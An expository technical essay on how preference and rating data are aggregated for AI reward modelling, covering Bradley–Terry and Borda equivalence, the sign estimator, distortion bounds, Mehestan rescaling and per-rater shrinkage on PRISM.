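Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons doesn't change the order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for unlimited data in which every pair is equally likely to come up and every answer can have its own reward. The reason is short. Write $g(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ for the Bradley–Terry curve and $p(a,b)$ for the share of comparisons that *a* wins against *b*. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins:

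$$\sum_b g\big(R(a) - R(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b)$$

If both sums include the comparison of *a* with itself, counted as one half, the left side is the same increasing function of $R(a)$ for every answer. The right side is the Borda count, apart from a constant and a scale factor. An answer with a higher Borda count therefore gets a higher reward. For P, Q and R, the fitted rewards are about 0.53 for D, 0.17 for C, -0.17 for B and -0.53 for A.

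Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that an answer's Borda count equals the average of its percentiles across people. A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons therefore orders answers in essentially the same way as the ReasonEdit procedure. Both compress extreme preferences, since an answer can't rise above a person's top percentile however much that person values it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps students with college applications. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the assistant mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it yields an average gain of 1.2 units but loses 80% of the comparisons, so an assistant trained on those comparisons leaves it out. They also point out that compressing strong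 preferences in this way can be useful, because serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They proved that no method that sees only unlabelled choices of this kind can always recover the order of average utilities, even from an unlimited number of choices. The order is correct if people's departures from the average utility follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer and are independent between answers. The grant does not meet this condition, because people disagree about it far more than about most advice.

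### The hidden weights in pairwise data

That proof assumes that each person always chooses the answer they prefer. Real people are less consistent, and how consistently they choose may indicate how strong their preference is. Someone who picks the same answer 99 times out of 100 probably sees a bigger difference than someone who picks it 60 times. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) worked out what standard training does with this information in *The Sign Estimator*.

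They describe each answer by a list of features and each person by a list of weights, β, so that the person's utility for an answer is the weighted sum of its features. For a pair of answers, let *x* be the difference between their features. The person picks the first answer with probability $g(x \cdot \beta)$. Training looks for a single list of weights, *b*, to represent everyone. At the best fit,

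$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[g(x \cdot b)\,x\big] = \mathbb{E}_\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[g(x \cdot \beta)\,x\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over pairs and $\mathbb{E}_\beta$ an average over people. Predicted and actual choices then go with the features to the same extent.

Now suppose the differences *x* follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix *V*. A standard identity called Stein's lemma gives

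$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[g(x \cdot \beta)\,x\big] = V\beta\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[g'(x \cdot \beta)\big]$$

where $g'$ is the slope of the curve. Applying this to both sides and cancelling *V* leaves

$$b\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[g'(x \cdot b)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w(\beta)\,\beta\big], \qquad w(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[g'(x \cdot \beta)\big]$$

The factor beside *b* is positive, so *b* is proportional to a weighted average of people's β. The slope of the curve is $g(1-g)$, which is also the variance of a choice that goes one way with probability *g*. Each person's utilities therefore count in proportion to the average variance of that person's choices. A 50–50 choice has a variance of 0.25, and a 99–1 choice about 0.01, so pairwise data implicitly give more weight to a unit of utility from a rater whose choices are less certain.

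As a person's utilities grow, their weight falls to zero, but it multiplies those growing utilities, so the product levels off above zero. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that, in the limit, training ignores the people who care most. Let *s* be the standard deviation of a person's utility differences across pairs. The weight is close to 1/4 when *s* is small and close to 0.4/*s* when *s* is large. A person with an *s* of 10 has about a fifth of the weight of a person with an *s* of 1 but ten times the utilities, and so about 1.9 times the total influence.

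Training on pairwise comparisons in effect combines two of the earlier rules. For people who waver on most pairs, it divides each person's utilities by roughly the same number, which amounts to adding their utilities unchanged. For very decisive people, it divides each person's utilities by a number proportional to the standard deviation of their utility differences, which amounts to standardizing them. People can train a reward model this way without choosing these divisors or knowing about them.

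An example from the same paper shows both the bias and its limit. A 70% majority values an option 1 unit above the alternative, and the other 30% value it *M* units below. If *M* is 3, the option's average utility is -0.2, but people choose it 52.6% of the time, so it gets the higher reward. It would still win if *M* were a million. If the majority were only 65%, however, a minority with a large enough *M* would prevail, because the majority's weak preference leads them to pick the alternative about a quarter of the time, while the minority always picks it. A large *M* therefore gives each member of the minority the influence of one completely reliable vote.

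Hesitation is also ambiguous. Someone may waver because the two answers seem equally good or because they are tired or rushed, and their choices look the same in both cases. Some statistical models therefore estimate each annotator's reliability. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes one in which annotator *u* prefers item *i* to item *j* with probability $g(\gamma_u(s_i - s_j))$. In this model, annotators with a large $\gamma_u$, whose choices are consistent, get more influence, and those who choose almost at random get less. This is the reverse of the bias in pooled training. It makes sense if everyone is trying to estimate the same scores $s_i$, but in a population with real disagreements, people with unusual tastes would look unreliable.

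### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a fix that needs no information about who made which choice. Standard training uses a loss that depends on how probable the model made each recorded choice. Their sign estimator instead finds the rewards for which the answer the person chose most often has the higher reward. If every answer can have its own reward, this is Kemeny's rule from voting theory, which selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes. For P, Q and R, it gives the order D, C, B, A.

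The sign estimator recovers the order of average utilities if people's utilities are symmetric around the average, so that for every person who likes an answer more than average, another likes it less by the same amount. Then the answer with the higher average utility also wins most of the comparisons, and following the majority on each pair recovers the order. The assumption fails in the example with the 70% majority. People still choose the option 52.6% of the time, so the estimator makes the same mistake as standard training, and it wouldn't help low-income students either.

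Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, or personas. For each persona, a language model received a summary of a real person's responses to a long survey and estimated how likely that person would be to prefer one answer to another, for 43,834 pairs from a public dataset. The researchers used these probabilities to calculate each persona's utilities, so they could compare any trained reward model with the true average. Standard training produced weights at an angle of 63° from the correct ones and disagreed with the average utilities on 11.6% of pairs. The sign estimator reduced the angle to 41° and the disagreement to 8.2%. When the researchers magnified the differences between personas about 3.5 times (twelve times the variance), the disagreement rose to 18.2% for standard training and 11.2% for the sign estimator.

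The improvement is encouraging because the personas' utilities did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. But the method still left a large angle, and simulated people may differ in simpler ways than real ones. The method may also need a lot of data. The proven bound on its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many comparisons.

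### What ignoring intensity can cost

Researchers measure how much utility can be lost by relying on rankings with *distortion*, which is the highest total utility that any option offers divided by the total utility of the option the rule selects, in the worst case. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two options. Half the people prefer *a* and half prefer *b*, so a rule that uses only rankings has no basis for favoring either and might pick *a*. But those who prefer *a* might be nearly indifferent, with a utility of about 1/2 for each option, while the others have a utility of 1 for *b* and 0 for *a*. Then *b* offers about three times as much total utility as *a*. Tossing a coin reduces the loss. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) proves that the best possible distortion for rules that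 may use chance is 3/2 with two options and grows with the square root of the number of options.

The Borda count has no upper limit on its distortion in this setting. Suppose half the participants rank four answers A, B, D, C and the other half rank them C, B, D, A. B gets 2 points from everybody and wins, since A and C average 1.5 and D gets 1. If everyone cares only about their favourite, B is worth nothing to anyone. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, does better by this measure. With *m* options, its winner is the favourite of at least 1/*m* of the voters, and if each voter's utilities add up to 1, a favourite is worth at least 1/*m*. The winner's total is therefore at least $1/m^2$ of the highest possible total. Anshelevich and colleagues report that no deterministic rule can improve on the order of $m^2$. Few voting theorists would prefer plurality to Borda for this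 reason, because B might be a worthless second choice or a compromise that everyone finds almost as good as their favourite.

These calculations assume that each person's utilities add up to 1, which is itself a rescaling rule. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) adopts this unit-sum assumption "following the literature" and notes that it is equivalent to allowing any utilities and measuring normalized welfare. Other work assumes that each person's utilities run from 0 to 1 (unit-range), as in relative utilitarianism. Without such an assumption, one person's enormous utilities could make the loss arbitrarily large. Aziz called this reason for normalizing self-serving.

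The choice matters even for three people. Suppose an analyst knows only the rankings of P, Q and R and selects D. Another answer could have at most twice D's total utility if each person's utilities run from 0 to 1, but it could have five times as much if they add up to 1. With the actual ratings, the best answer's total is 1.59 times D's in raw points, 1.08 times after min-max rescaling, and 1.74 times if each person's ratings add up to 1. An analyst therefore has to decide how to compare people before using distortion to judge whether to use ranks.

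### Distortion in AI training

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied the idea to training on human preferences. In their model, each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers answer *a* to answer *b* with probability $g(\beta(u(a) - u(b)))$. Here β is a single number that measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At a β of 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3% of cases, and an answer worth 0.2 more than another in 73%. They proved that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

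$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

for a large number of answers. At a β of 5, this is about 2.5. In a population that comes close to this limit, 4.8% of users value one answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value that answer at 0 and all the others at 0.02. The first answer wins exactly half its comparisons, so nothing in the data sets it apart, yet its average utility is 2.5 times that of any other.

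The bound gets worse as people choose more reliably, because inconsistent choices are the only evidence of intensity in such data, and perfectly consistent choices reduce it to rankings. But some inconsistency is enough to limit the distortion of the Borda count. Gölz and colleagues put its distortion at no more than the square of the expression above. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered this limit to twice the expression, which reduces it from about 6.4 to 5.1 when β is 5. Neither limit depends on the number of candidates. Alipour and Goyal also show that plurality does badly under these conditions, with distortion that can grow with the number of candidates or exponentially with β, whichever is smaller.

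An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons, without giving answers scores. After Q's swap of B and D, for instance, it would choose B, C and D equally often. This method guarantees the lowest possible distortion for the average user. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee doesn't extend to subgroups, so a particular group of users can still fare much worse.

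Gölz and colleagues also proved that under the usual limit on how far training can move a model, the distortion of reward-model training can grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee. A later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, again including Haghtalab, is more favourable to standard practice. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* attributes the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the original model tends to give. When the two match, reward-model training with a cap on rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. Developers can therefore avoid much of the loss by collecting comparisons of the model's own answers.

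Gölz and colleagues note that assuming utilities lie between 0 and 1 is weaker than assuming unit-sum or unit-range. But using one β for everyone also sets a common unit for comparing people. It treats two users who choose equally reliably between the same answers as caring equally, and a careful user as caring more than a hasty one. Distortion measured this way therefore relies on comparing how much people care by how consistently they choose.

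Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, instead normalize the weights each person gives to an answer's features. They assume that utilities are weighted sums of these features, and require each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, which they say can be seen as giving everyone equal influence. Their bounds depend on the number of features, not the number of answers, so repeated answers from a model don't weaken them. The best rule that uses chance has a distortion on the order of the square root of the number of features. They repeat part of the analysis with weights whose squares sum to 1, and the same two ways of normalizing arose for the heart transplant weights.

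These guarantees describe the worst case, and the loss on particular datasets can be much smaller. Ge and colleagues calculated the largest loss compatible with people's actual rankings in a set of film ratings and a survey of opinions on abortion. As they described the options with more features, the theoretical limit rose, but the calculated loss from knowing only the rankings fell.

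## Rescaling when participants rate different answers

P, Q and R each rated all four answers, but most AI rating projects have far too many answers for every participant to rate them all. CoVal's participants each saw up to 20 of almost a thousand prompts. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so hardly any two of them rated the same answer.

Adding up incomplete ratings would favour answers that many people happened to rate, so analysts usually average the ratings that each answer received. If $N_a$ is the group of $n_a$ participants who rated answer *a*, its collective score is

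$$S(a) = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i \in N_a} \frac{r_{ia} - c_i}{d_i}$$

### The offset starts to matter

The offset $c_i$ no longer cancels out of a comparison if a participant rated only one of the two answers. Suppose Q never saw D. The average raw ratings are then 60 for A, 56.7 for B, 37.3 for C and 31 for D. Subtracting 40 from all of Q's ratings doesn't change Q's preferences, but it lowers the averages for A, B and C by 13.3 points each and leaves D at 31, so D overtakes C.

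Calculating the offset from each person's own ratings creates a different problem, because the offset then depends on which answers the person saw. Suppose two participants use the slider in the same way. One rates two answers 80 and 90, and the other rates two different answers 20 and 90. Min-max rescaling turns both the 80 and the 20 into 0, so a good answer ties with a bad one. If the first participant had also seen the answer the second rated 20, the 80 would have become 0.86.

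The divisors are 10 for the first participant and 70 for the second, so a point from the first counts seven times as much as a point from the second. This difference comes only from which answers they saw. Standardization and ranks do no better, because they also give the 80 and the 20 the same value. Leaving the ratings unchanged would preserve the difference between the 80 and the 20, but an answer's score would then depend on whether generous or strict people rated it.

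An analyst can remove the offset by comparing only answers that the same person rated, as pairwise training does. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, combine such comparisons with ratings. Their model treats each rating as a comparison with an imaginary answer, whose score it estimates along with those of the real answers. They found that, for a fixed data budget, collecting both kinds of judgment can beat collecting only one when ordering the best answers correctly matters most and researchers concentrate the comparisons on those answers. However, the imaginary answer sets a single baseline for all the ratings, so one such model fitted to several people's ratings won't correct for some of them being stricter than others.

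### Why rescaling each person separately fails

*Robust Sparse Voting*, by researchers at the Swiss university EPFL and the Tournesol association, calls scale habits "expression styles". In peer review, for example, junior reviewers may stick to weak verdicts while others use definitive ones, and some reviewers are always kind or always harsh. A paper's outcome can then depend on who reviews it. Papers aren't assigned at random either, because some reviewers prefer to review only excellent papers and others choose papers that are easy to reject.

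The researchers propose a minimal test, called sparse unanimity, for any rule that handles incomplete ratings. If all participants agree about the answers, including how far apart they are, and differ only in their scale habits and in which answers they rate, the rule should recover the values they agree on, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The test assumes that every answer has enough raters and that any two participants have rated at least two of the same answers, with each participant giving those two answers different ratings.

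In their example, half the participants rate the first three of four answers and the other half rate the last three. The first group subtracts 1 from the agreed values, while the second doubles them and adds 2. The last two rows of the table show the results of averaging min-max ratings and of using Mehestan, the researchers' own algorithm.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
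| Agreed value | -2 | -1 | 1 | 2 |
| First group's rating | -3 | -2 | 0 | – |
| Second group's rating | – | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Average after min-max rescaling | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Mehestan | -0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

The middle gap is twice as large as each outer gap in the agreed values, but four times as large after min-max rescaling. Rescaling keeps the answers in the right order but distorts the distances between them, even though the participants agree on the values.

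The errors can be much worse than this. The researchers prove that no rule can guarantee sparse unanimity if it rescales each person's ratings separately and then combines the results answer by answer. The theorem assumes that the rescaling removes each person's zero and unit, treats all answers alike and doesn't jump when a rating changes slightly. It also sets mild conditions on how the rule combines the ratings. Min-max rescaling and standardization both meet these conditions, whether the analyst then takes the mean or the median.

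The proof uses a long list of answers whose agreed values are 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each person rates the first two answers and one other. People who rate the third report 1, 2 and 3, and people who rate the hundredth report 1, 2 and 100. Min-max rescaling gives both the third and the hundredth answer a score of 1. Standardization gives them 1.22 and 1.41. As the list grows, the correlation between the collective scores and the agreed values falls to zero.

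In this example, using the first two answers as reference points would solve the problem. If we rescale each person's ratings so that the first answer gets 0 and the second gets 1, then the third gets 2 and the hundredth gets 99. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the method treats two answers differently from the rest. But the method works only if everyone rates both reference answers and sees a clear difference between them.

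### How Mehestan finds a common scale

Mehestan, which takes its name from one of Asia's earliest proto-parliaments, uses whatever answers people happen to share. It starts with min-max rescaling of each participant's ratings. Next, it compares every participant *n* with every other participant *m* who has a usable pair of answers in common with *n*. For each such pair, it divides *m*'s rescaled gap by *n*'s. The average of these ratios is *m*'s vote on how far to stretch *n*'s ratings:

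$$s_{nm} = \frac{1}{|C_{nm}|}\sum_{(a,b) \in C_{nm}} \frac{|\tilde r_{ma} - \tilde r_{mb}|}{|\tilde r_{na} - \tilde r_{nb}|}$$

Here $\tilde r$ is a rating after min-max rescaling, and $C_{nm}$ is the set of answer pairs that both people rated, each giving the two answers different ratings. Apart from some protection against extreme votes, participant *n*'s scaling factor is the average of these votes, including *n*'s own vote of 1.

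Suppose the first participant still rates two answers 80 and 90, and the second now gives those answers the same ratings and a third answer 20. Min-max rescaling puts the shared answers 1 apart for the first participant and 1/7 apart for the second. The first participant's scaling factor is the average of 1 and 1/7, or 0.57, and the second's is the average of 1 and 7, or 4. Multiplying by these factors puts the shared answers 0.57 apart for both participants, which removes the sevenfold difference in influence.

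A similar calculation determines how far to shift each person's ratings. For every answer that two people share, Mehestan takes the difference between their stretched ratings. It averages these differences over the shared answers, and then over the other participants. In the four-answer example, both groups put answers 2 and 3 the same distance apart after min-max rescaling, so every scaling factor is 1. But the first group's ratings of these answers are higher by 1/3. Mehestan lowers the first group's ratings by 1/6 and raises the second group's by the same amount. The two groups then agree on the shared answers, and the distances in the bottom row of the table are correct.

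### Limiting each participant's effect

If only one person has rated an answer, that person determines its mean and its median. Someone who wanted to manipulate the results could look for answers that nobody else had rated. Mehestan therefore finishes with a regularized median. With $\hat r_{ia}$ as participant *i*'s rating after the stretch and shift, it gives answer *a* the score *z* that minimizes

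$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_{i \in N_a} |z - \hat r_{ia}|$$

Each rating pulls the score toward itself with a force of 1, whatever the distance between them. The first term pulls the score toward 0 with a force of *z*/*L*. If *L* is 0.1, one person rating an answer 1 can raise its score only to 0.1, and it takes ten such ratings to reach 1. Removing one person's ratings never changes a score by more than *L*, so a group of five can't move it by more than 5*L*.

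In the full algorithm, people also affect the scores indirectly, through other participants' scaling factors and shifts. Mehestan therefore uses *L*/7 instead of *L* at each stage, which keeps a person's total effect within *L*. When it averages the votes on scaling factors and shifts, it trims votes far from a regularized median, and it trims less as the number of participants grows.

These limits make the method need more data. The proof guarantees that Mehestan recovers the agreed values if the number of people who rate each answer exceeds

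$$\frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between agreed values}}{\text{smallest gap between agreed values}}\right)^2$$

In the four-answer example, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so with an *L* of 0.1 the guarantee requires more than 1,280 raters for every answer. Fewer may be enough in practice, but an answer with just a few raters will stay close to 0 however much they like it.

The median also gives little weight to strong preferences. The three min-max ratings of A are 1, 0 and 0, so their median is 0 and P's enthusiasm has no effect on A's score. Fageot and colleagues' model also limits influence, but it limits the influence of each rating or comparison, so someone who submits more of them can have more effect.

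The researchers tested Mehestan on simulated data with 150 voters and 300 options. All the honest voters agreed about the options but used different scales, and each rated only some of them. To imitate biased assignment, the researchers also removed the top fifth of options from half the voters' ratings and the bottom fifth from the other half's. Mehestan recovered the agreed values well when people rated enough options. Taking the median of min-max ratings did not, even with more ratings per person. When ratings were very scarce, min-max rescaling did better than Mehestan because too few people had rated the same options.

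In another simulation, malicious voters all submitted the same random scores for every option, while honest voters rated only about 8% of the options. Mehestan was much more accurate with an *L* of 0.1 than without a limit. When everyone was honest, the limit reduced its accuracy only slightly. Since the honest voters never disagreed, neither test measures how well Mehestan combines conflicting preferences.

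### Should other people set your scale?

Under Mehestan, a person's divisor depends partly on how other people rate. Someone who opposes P could give nearly equal ratings to answers that P rates far apart, which counts as a vote to shrink P's scale. *Robust Sparse Voting* warns that such a voter might try to erase another person's preferences from the result. The cap limits how much any one person can shrink P's scale, but a large group could shrink it more.

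Honest disagreement can also distort the scaling factors. P rates C and D only 2 points apart because P dislikes both. After min-max rescaling, Q's gap between these answers is 22.5 times as large as P's, and R's is 20 times as large. The formula therefore adjusts P's ratings as if P compressed the scale, although they run from 0 to 100. Without any trimming or cap, the scaling factors are 3.15 for P, 2.16 for Q and 1.51 for R. P thus has more weight relative to Q and R than under min-max rescaling, and C narrowly beats D. The sparse unanimity guarantee doesn't cover cases like this. The researchers conjecture that no rule with a cap on individual influence can always recover a majority's preferences.

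If participants are all estimating the same quality, setting one person's scale from other people's ratings is like checking a thermometer against others in the same room. This rescaling is harder to justify if the ratings are votes. Mehestan violates Börgers and Choo's separability axiom, since other people's ratings affect the exchange rate between two participants. Participants also can't know how much their ratings will count, because that depends on what other people do.

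Still, rescaling each person's ratings separately doesn't let people control their own influence, because the answers they see affect their divisors. If the software assigns answers at random, at least nobody can manipulate this effect. An analyst who regards the ratings as votes could avoid both problems by asking everyone to rate the same few answers and calculating the divisors from those ratings.

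Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare YouTube videos, uses Mehestan. Tournesol's *Pipeline* documentation lists it as part of the default procedure, with a cap of 0.1. The software first converts each volunteer's comparisons into scores. It then uses a small group of at most 100 sufficiently active volunteers, called scalers, to find a common scale for everyone. For each video, it combines people's scores with a regularized 20th percentile instead of a median, so a video needs support from most of its raters to score well. It also gives people unequal voting rights, partly according to whether other users vouch for them.

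### A slope and an offset for each rater

PRISM's participants have too few answers in common for Mehestan. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, uses the scores of a reward model as the common reference instead. Raj trained the reward model on preferences pooled across PRISM participants, then assumed that participant *i*'s rating of answer *a* follows a straight line:

$$r_{ia} = \alpha_i R(a) + \beta_i + \varepsilon_{ia}$$

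Here *R(a)* is the reward model's score for the answer. The slope $\alpha_i$ is how many points the participant's rating tends to rise per unit of reward, $\beta_i$ is the participant's offset, and $\varepsilon_{ia}$ is random error. This is the equation for scale habits, with the reward replacing the participant's own strength of preference.

A line fitted to a few ratings from one person is unreliable. PEBS, which stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, therefore moves each person's estimate toward the population average:

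$$\alpha_i^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_i\,\alpha_i^{\text{own}} + (1 - \omega_i)\,\alpha_{\text{pop}}, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_i}$$

The weight $\omega_i$ depends on the variance in slopes between people, $\tau^2$, and the variance $V_i$, which measures the uncertainty in this person's own estimate. The offsets have a similar formula with their own variances. Since $V_i$ falls as a person rates more answers, PEBS treats people with few ratings more like the average person.

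With Raj's figures for PRISM, PEBS gives the offset estimated from a person's own *n* ratings a weight of about *n*/(*n* + 4.8), and the average offset gets the rest. The weight on the person's own ratings is 0.56 for someone with six ratings, the fewest in the study, and 0.97 for someone with 144, the most. If the average offset is 60 and a person's own ratings suggest 80, PEBS uses about 71 after six ratings and 79 after 144.

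Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants by fitting the lines to some of each person's ratings and predicting the rest. Using one line for everybody produced a typical error of 25.52 points on the slider. Fitting each person separately reduced the error to 23.73, and shrinkage reduced it to 23.33, which is 8.58% less than with one line. The improvement fell to 5.88% when Raj predicted ratings in conversations left out of the fit. Most of the benefit came from learning how generous each person is, since shrinking only the offsets gave an improvement of 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for shrinking only the slopes.

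PEBS needed at least five ratings per person to beat the single line, and with about three it did worse than the line. Fitting each person separately without shrinkage needed about 20 ratings per person to match the single line.

PEBS didn't improve the reward model's ability to tell which of two answers a participant preferred. Its accuracy was 68.34% with or without individual lines, as it had to be. The predicted difference between a participant's ratings of *a* and *b* is

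$$\alpha_i\big(R(a) - R(b)\big)$$

When two answers are compared, the offset cancels, and multiplying by a positive slope can't change which answer scores higher. (One participant had a slightly negative slope after shrinkage, but the measured accuracy didn't change.) Individual lines can help only where the size of a difference matters, as it does in the Bradley–Terry training loss, which fell by 5.7%. Accuracy can change if developers use the corrected rewards to relabel the preference pairs and then train a new model. When Raj did this with two models, accuracy on new users rose by 8.8 percentage points for one and 12.9 for the other.

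The improvement on PRISM appeared with all three reward models Raj tried, but results on another test were much less consistent. That test's dataset did not identify individual raters, so Raj treated five qualities of an answer, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters. After training on coherence, PEBS reduced the error in predicting coherence by 42% for Phi-3-medium-14B but increased it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and by 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. The two failing models' predictions varied very little from answer to answer, which could explain the failures because small variations in reward make slopes hard to estimate, but Raj did not establish the cause. An analyst who uses a reward model as the common reference should at least check that its scores vary enough to estimate slopes.

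Raj also tested whether ratings could be adjusted by demographic group instead of by person, by checking whether people's slopes and offsets were related to their age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. After correction for multiple tests, the only remaining link was between gender and the offset, and gender explained 1.8% of the variation. Giving each group its own offset would therefore correct very little, because people within the same group differ so much.

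### Predicting a rating and deciding how much it counts

PEBS estimates what rating a person would give, not how much that rating should count. Dividing ratings by its slopes would be a poor way to rescale them, because the slopes depend on how far people agree with the reward model as well as on how widely they spread their ratings. On PRISM, Raj found that differences in slope came mainly from differences in what people value, not from random error in their ratings.

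A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the choices of P, Q and R puts D first and A last. Fitting a line between the model's rewards and each person's ratings, without shrinkage, gives slopes of about -103 for P, 12 for Q and 18 for R. The negative slope helps to predict P's ratings, since P likes what the others dislike. But dividing P's ratings by -103 would count P's support for A as opposition to it.

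Even for people who agree with the reward model, shrinkage would make influence depend on how many answers someone had rated. Suppose the average slope is 20, but one participant has a slope of 5 because they habitually use a narrow range. If $\omega_i$ is 0.25, the shrunk slope is about 16, and dividing by it gives this person less than a third of the influence they would have under full correction. If they rated many more answers and $\omega_i$ rose to 0.95, they would have 87% of their fully corrected influence. Shrinking the divisors is therefore a compromise between leaving ratings alone and fully rescaling them. Like a minimum divisor, it would also limit the influence of nearly indifferent participants.

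Raj reports that shrinkage helped 71.9% of participants and hurt 28.1%, and recommends auditing its effects on minority raters when unusual views matter to the decision. People with few ratings move furthest toward the average, and they may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups. For prediction, larger errors for some people may be acceptable if the average error falls. If the ratings are votes, people who lose influence because the analyst replaced their scale with the average have a reasonable complaint, even if most predictions improved.

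## Is a narrow range of ratings a habit or an opinion?

Q's narrow range, from 40 to 60, could come from a habit of avoiding the ends of the slider or from seeing little difference between the answers. Dividing by that range corrects for the habit, but if Q saw little difference, it turns a mild preference into a strong one that Q never had.

Low ratings raise a similar problem, because someone who rates every answer around 20 may be a harsh judge or may have received bad answers. In an appendix to PRISM, Kirk and colleagues compare a consistently optimistic rater with a consistently pessimistic one. If the two only use the slider differently, an analyst should standardize their ratings. But the pessimist may belong to a community whose questions the models answer badly, and standardizing would hide that. Kirk and colleagues concluded that they could not separate the two explanations with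 their data.

The offset cancels when the same people rated both answers, but it matters when a developer wants to know whom a model serves badly. If one community's ratings average 30 and another's average 70, subtracting each person's mean turns both averages into 0.

A rater may also use a narrow range because the answers are similar. After rating the opening answers, PRISM participants continued the conversation with their favourite model and rated two of its answers at a time. These later answers were more alike, and the same participants, using the same slider, gave them ratings that differed less.

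### Rating the same answer twice

Some PRISM participants happened to type the same prompt, often a greeting, and received the same answer. Kirk and colleagues found 40 such answers that at least two people had rated. The gap between the highest and lowest rating averaged 35.4 points. Eight people gave the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" ratings from 21 to 100. Three people who asked whether God exists received the one-word answer "yes" and rated it 71, 17 and 17.

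In 44 cases, one participant rated identical answers, and the ratings differed by only 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1. Imprecise slider placement therefore explains little of the difference between people. But almost all of these repeats arose because two models gave the same answer to one prompt, so the participant rated both at the same time. The gap therefore doesn't show whether people would give the same rating a week later.

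Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched PRISM for people who had rated the same answer inconsistently. They examined 44 cases with gaps of at least 15 points, including one person who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The average gap was about 35 points, but only because the researchers had selected cases with large gaps. In a broader set of 683 pairs of ratings, each given by one person to answers to identical or very similar prompts, about 20% differed by 15 points or more.

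Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to "non-attitudes", ratings from people who had no real preference to report. They thought another 14 reflected preferences formed on the spot, such as ratings of 87 and 54 for the same neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model. So a person's ratings may also vary widely because they are partly random, and adding up the raw ratings then gives extra weight to noise.

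Repeated ratings can reveal this noise, but they can't separate habit from opinion, because both persist. A cautious rater who gives two answers 45 and 55 will probably do so again next week, and so will someone who barely prefers one answer to the other. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly note that a consistency check won't catch someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative when others take it to mean emotionally supportive.

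Removing inconsistent raters isn't neutral either. In a separate dataset, in which people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

### When the choice of rule changes the result

Kirk and colleagues ranked PRISM's 21 models by their average raw ratings, and again after standardizing each participant's ratings across all of that person's conversations. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 1.0, so the two rankings agreed. (The figure has one decimal place, so as many as five of the 210 pairs could have switched without changing it.)

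A short calculation shows when the rules can disagree. Let $d_i$ be participant *i*'s range and $p_i$ the same person's pull between two answers after min-max rescaling. In raw points, the person's gap between the answers is $d_i p_i$. The average raw gap is therefore

$$\text{mean}(d \times p) = \text{mean}(d) \times \text{mean}(p) + \text{Cov}(d, p)$$

The covariance is positive if people with wide ranges tend to favour the first answer, and negative if they tend to favour the second. Since ranges are positive, the first term on the right always favours the answer that wins under min-max rescaling. The other answer can win on raw totals only if the covariance favours it and is larger in magnitude than the first term.

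For A against B, the average range is 46.7 and the average min-max pull is -0.233, and their product is -10.9. The covariance is positive, at 14.2, because P has the widest range and is the only one who prefers A. Adding the product and the covariance gives 3.3, so A wins the raw total even though B wins after rescaling.

With many participants, only a sizeable difference in average range can reverse a clear result. Suppose 55% of people prefer X and 45% prefer Y, and the gap between each person's ratings of X and Y is the same size after min-max normalization. Y wins the raw total only if its supporters' ranges are on average more than 1.22 times as wide as those of X's supporters. If the split is 60 to 40, they must be more than 1.5 times as wide.

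So if the width of people's ratings is unrelated to which answer they prefer, an analyst can rank the answers without knowing whether width is a habit or an opinion. That may be why the PRISM rankings agreed. The software chose the models at random, and hundreds of people rated each one, so differences in how people used the slider had a good chance of averaging out. We can infer much less from the agreement about individual answers with only a few raters, or about issues on which a passionate minority disagrees with a lukewarm majority.

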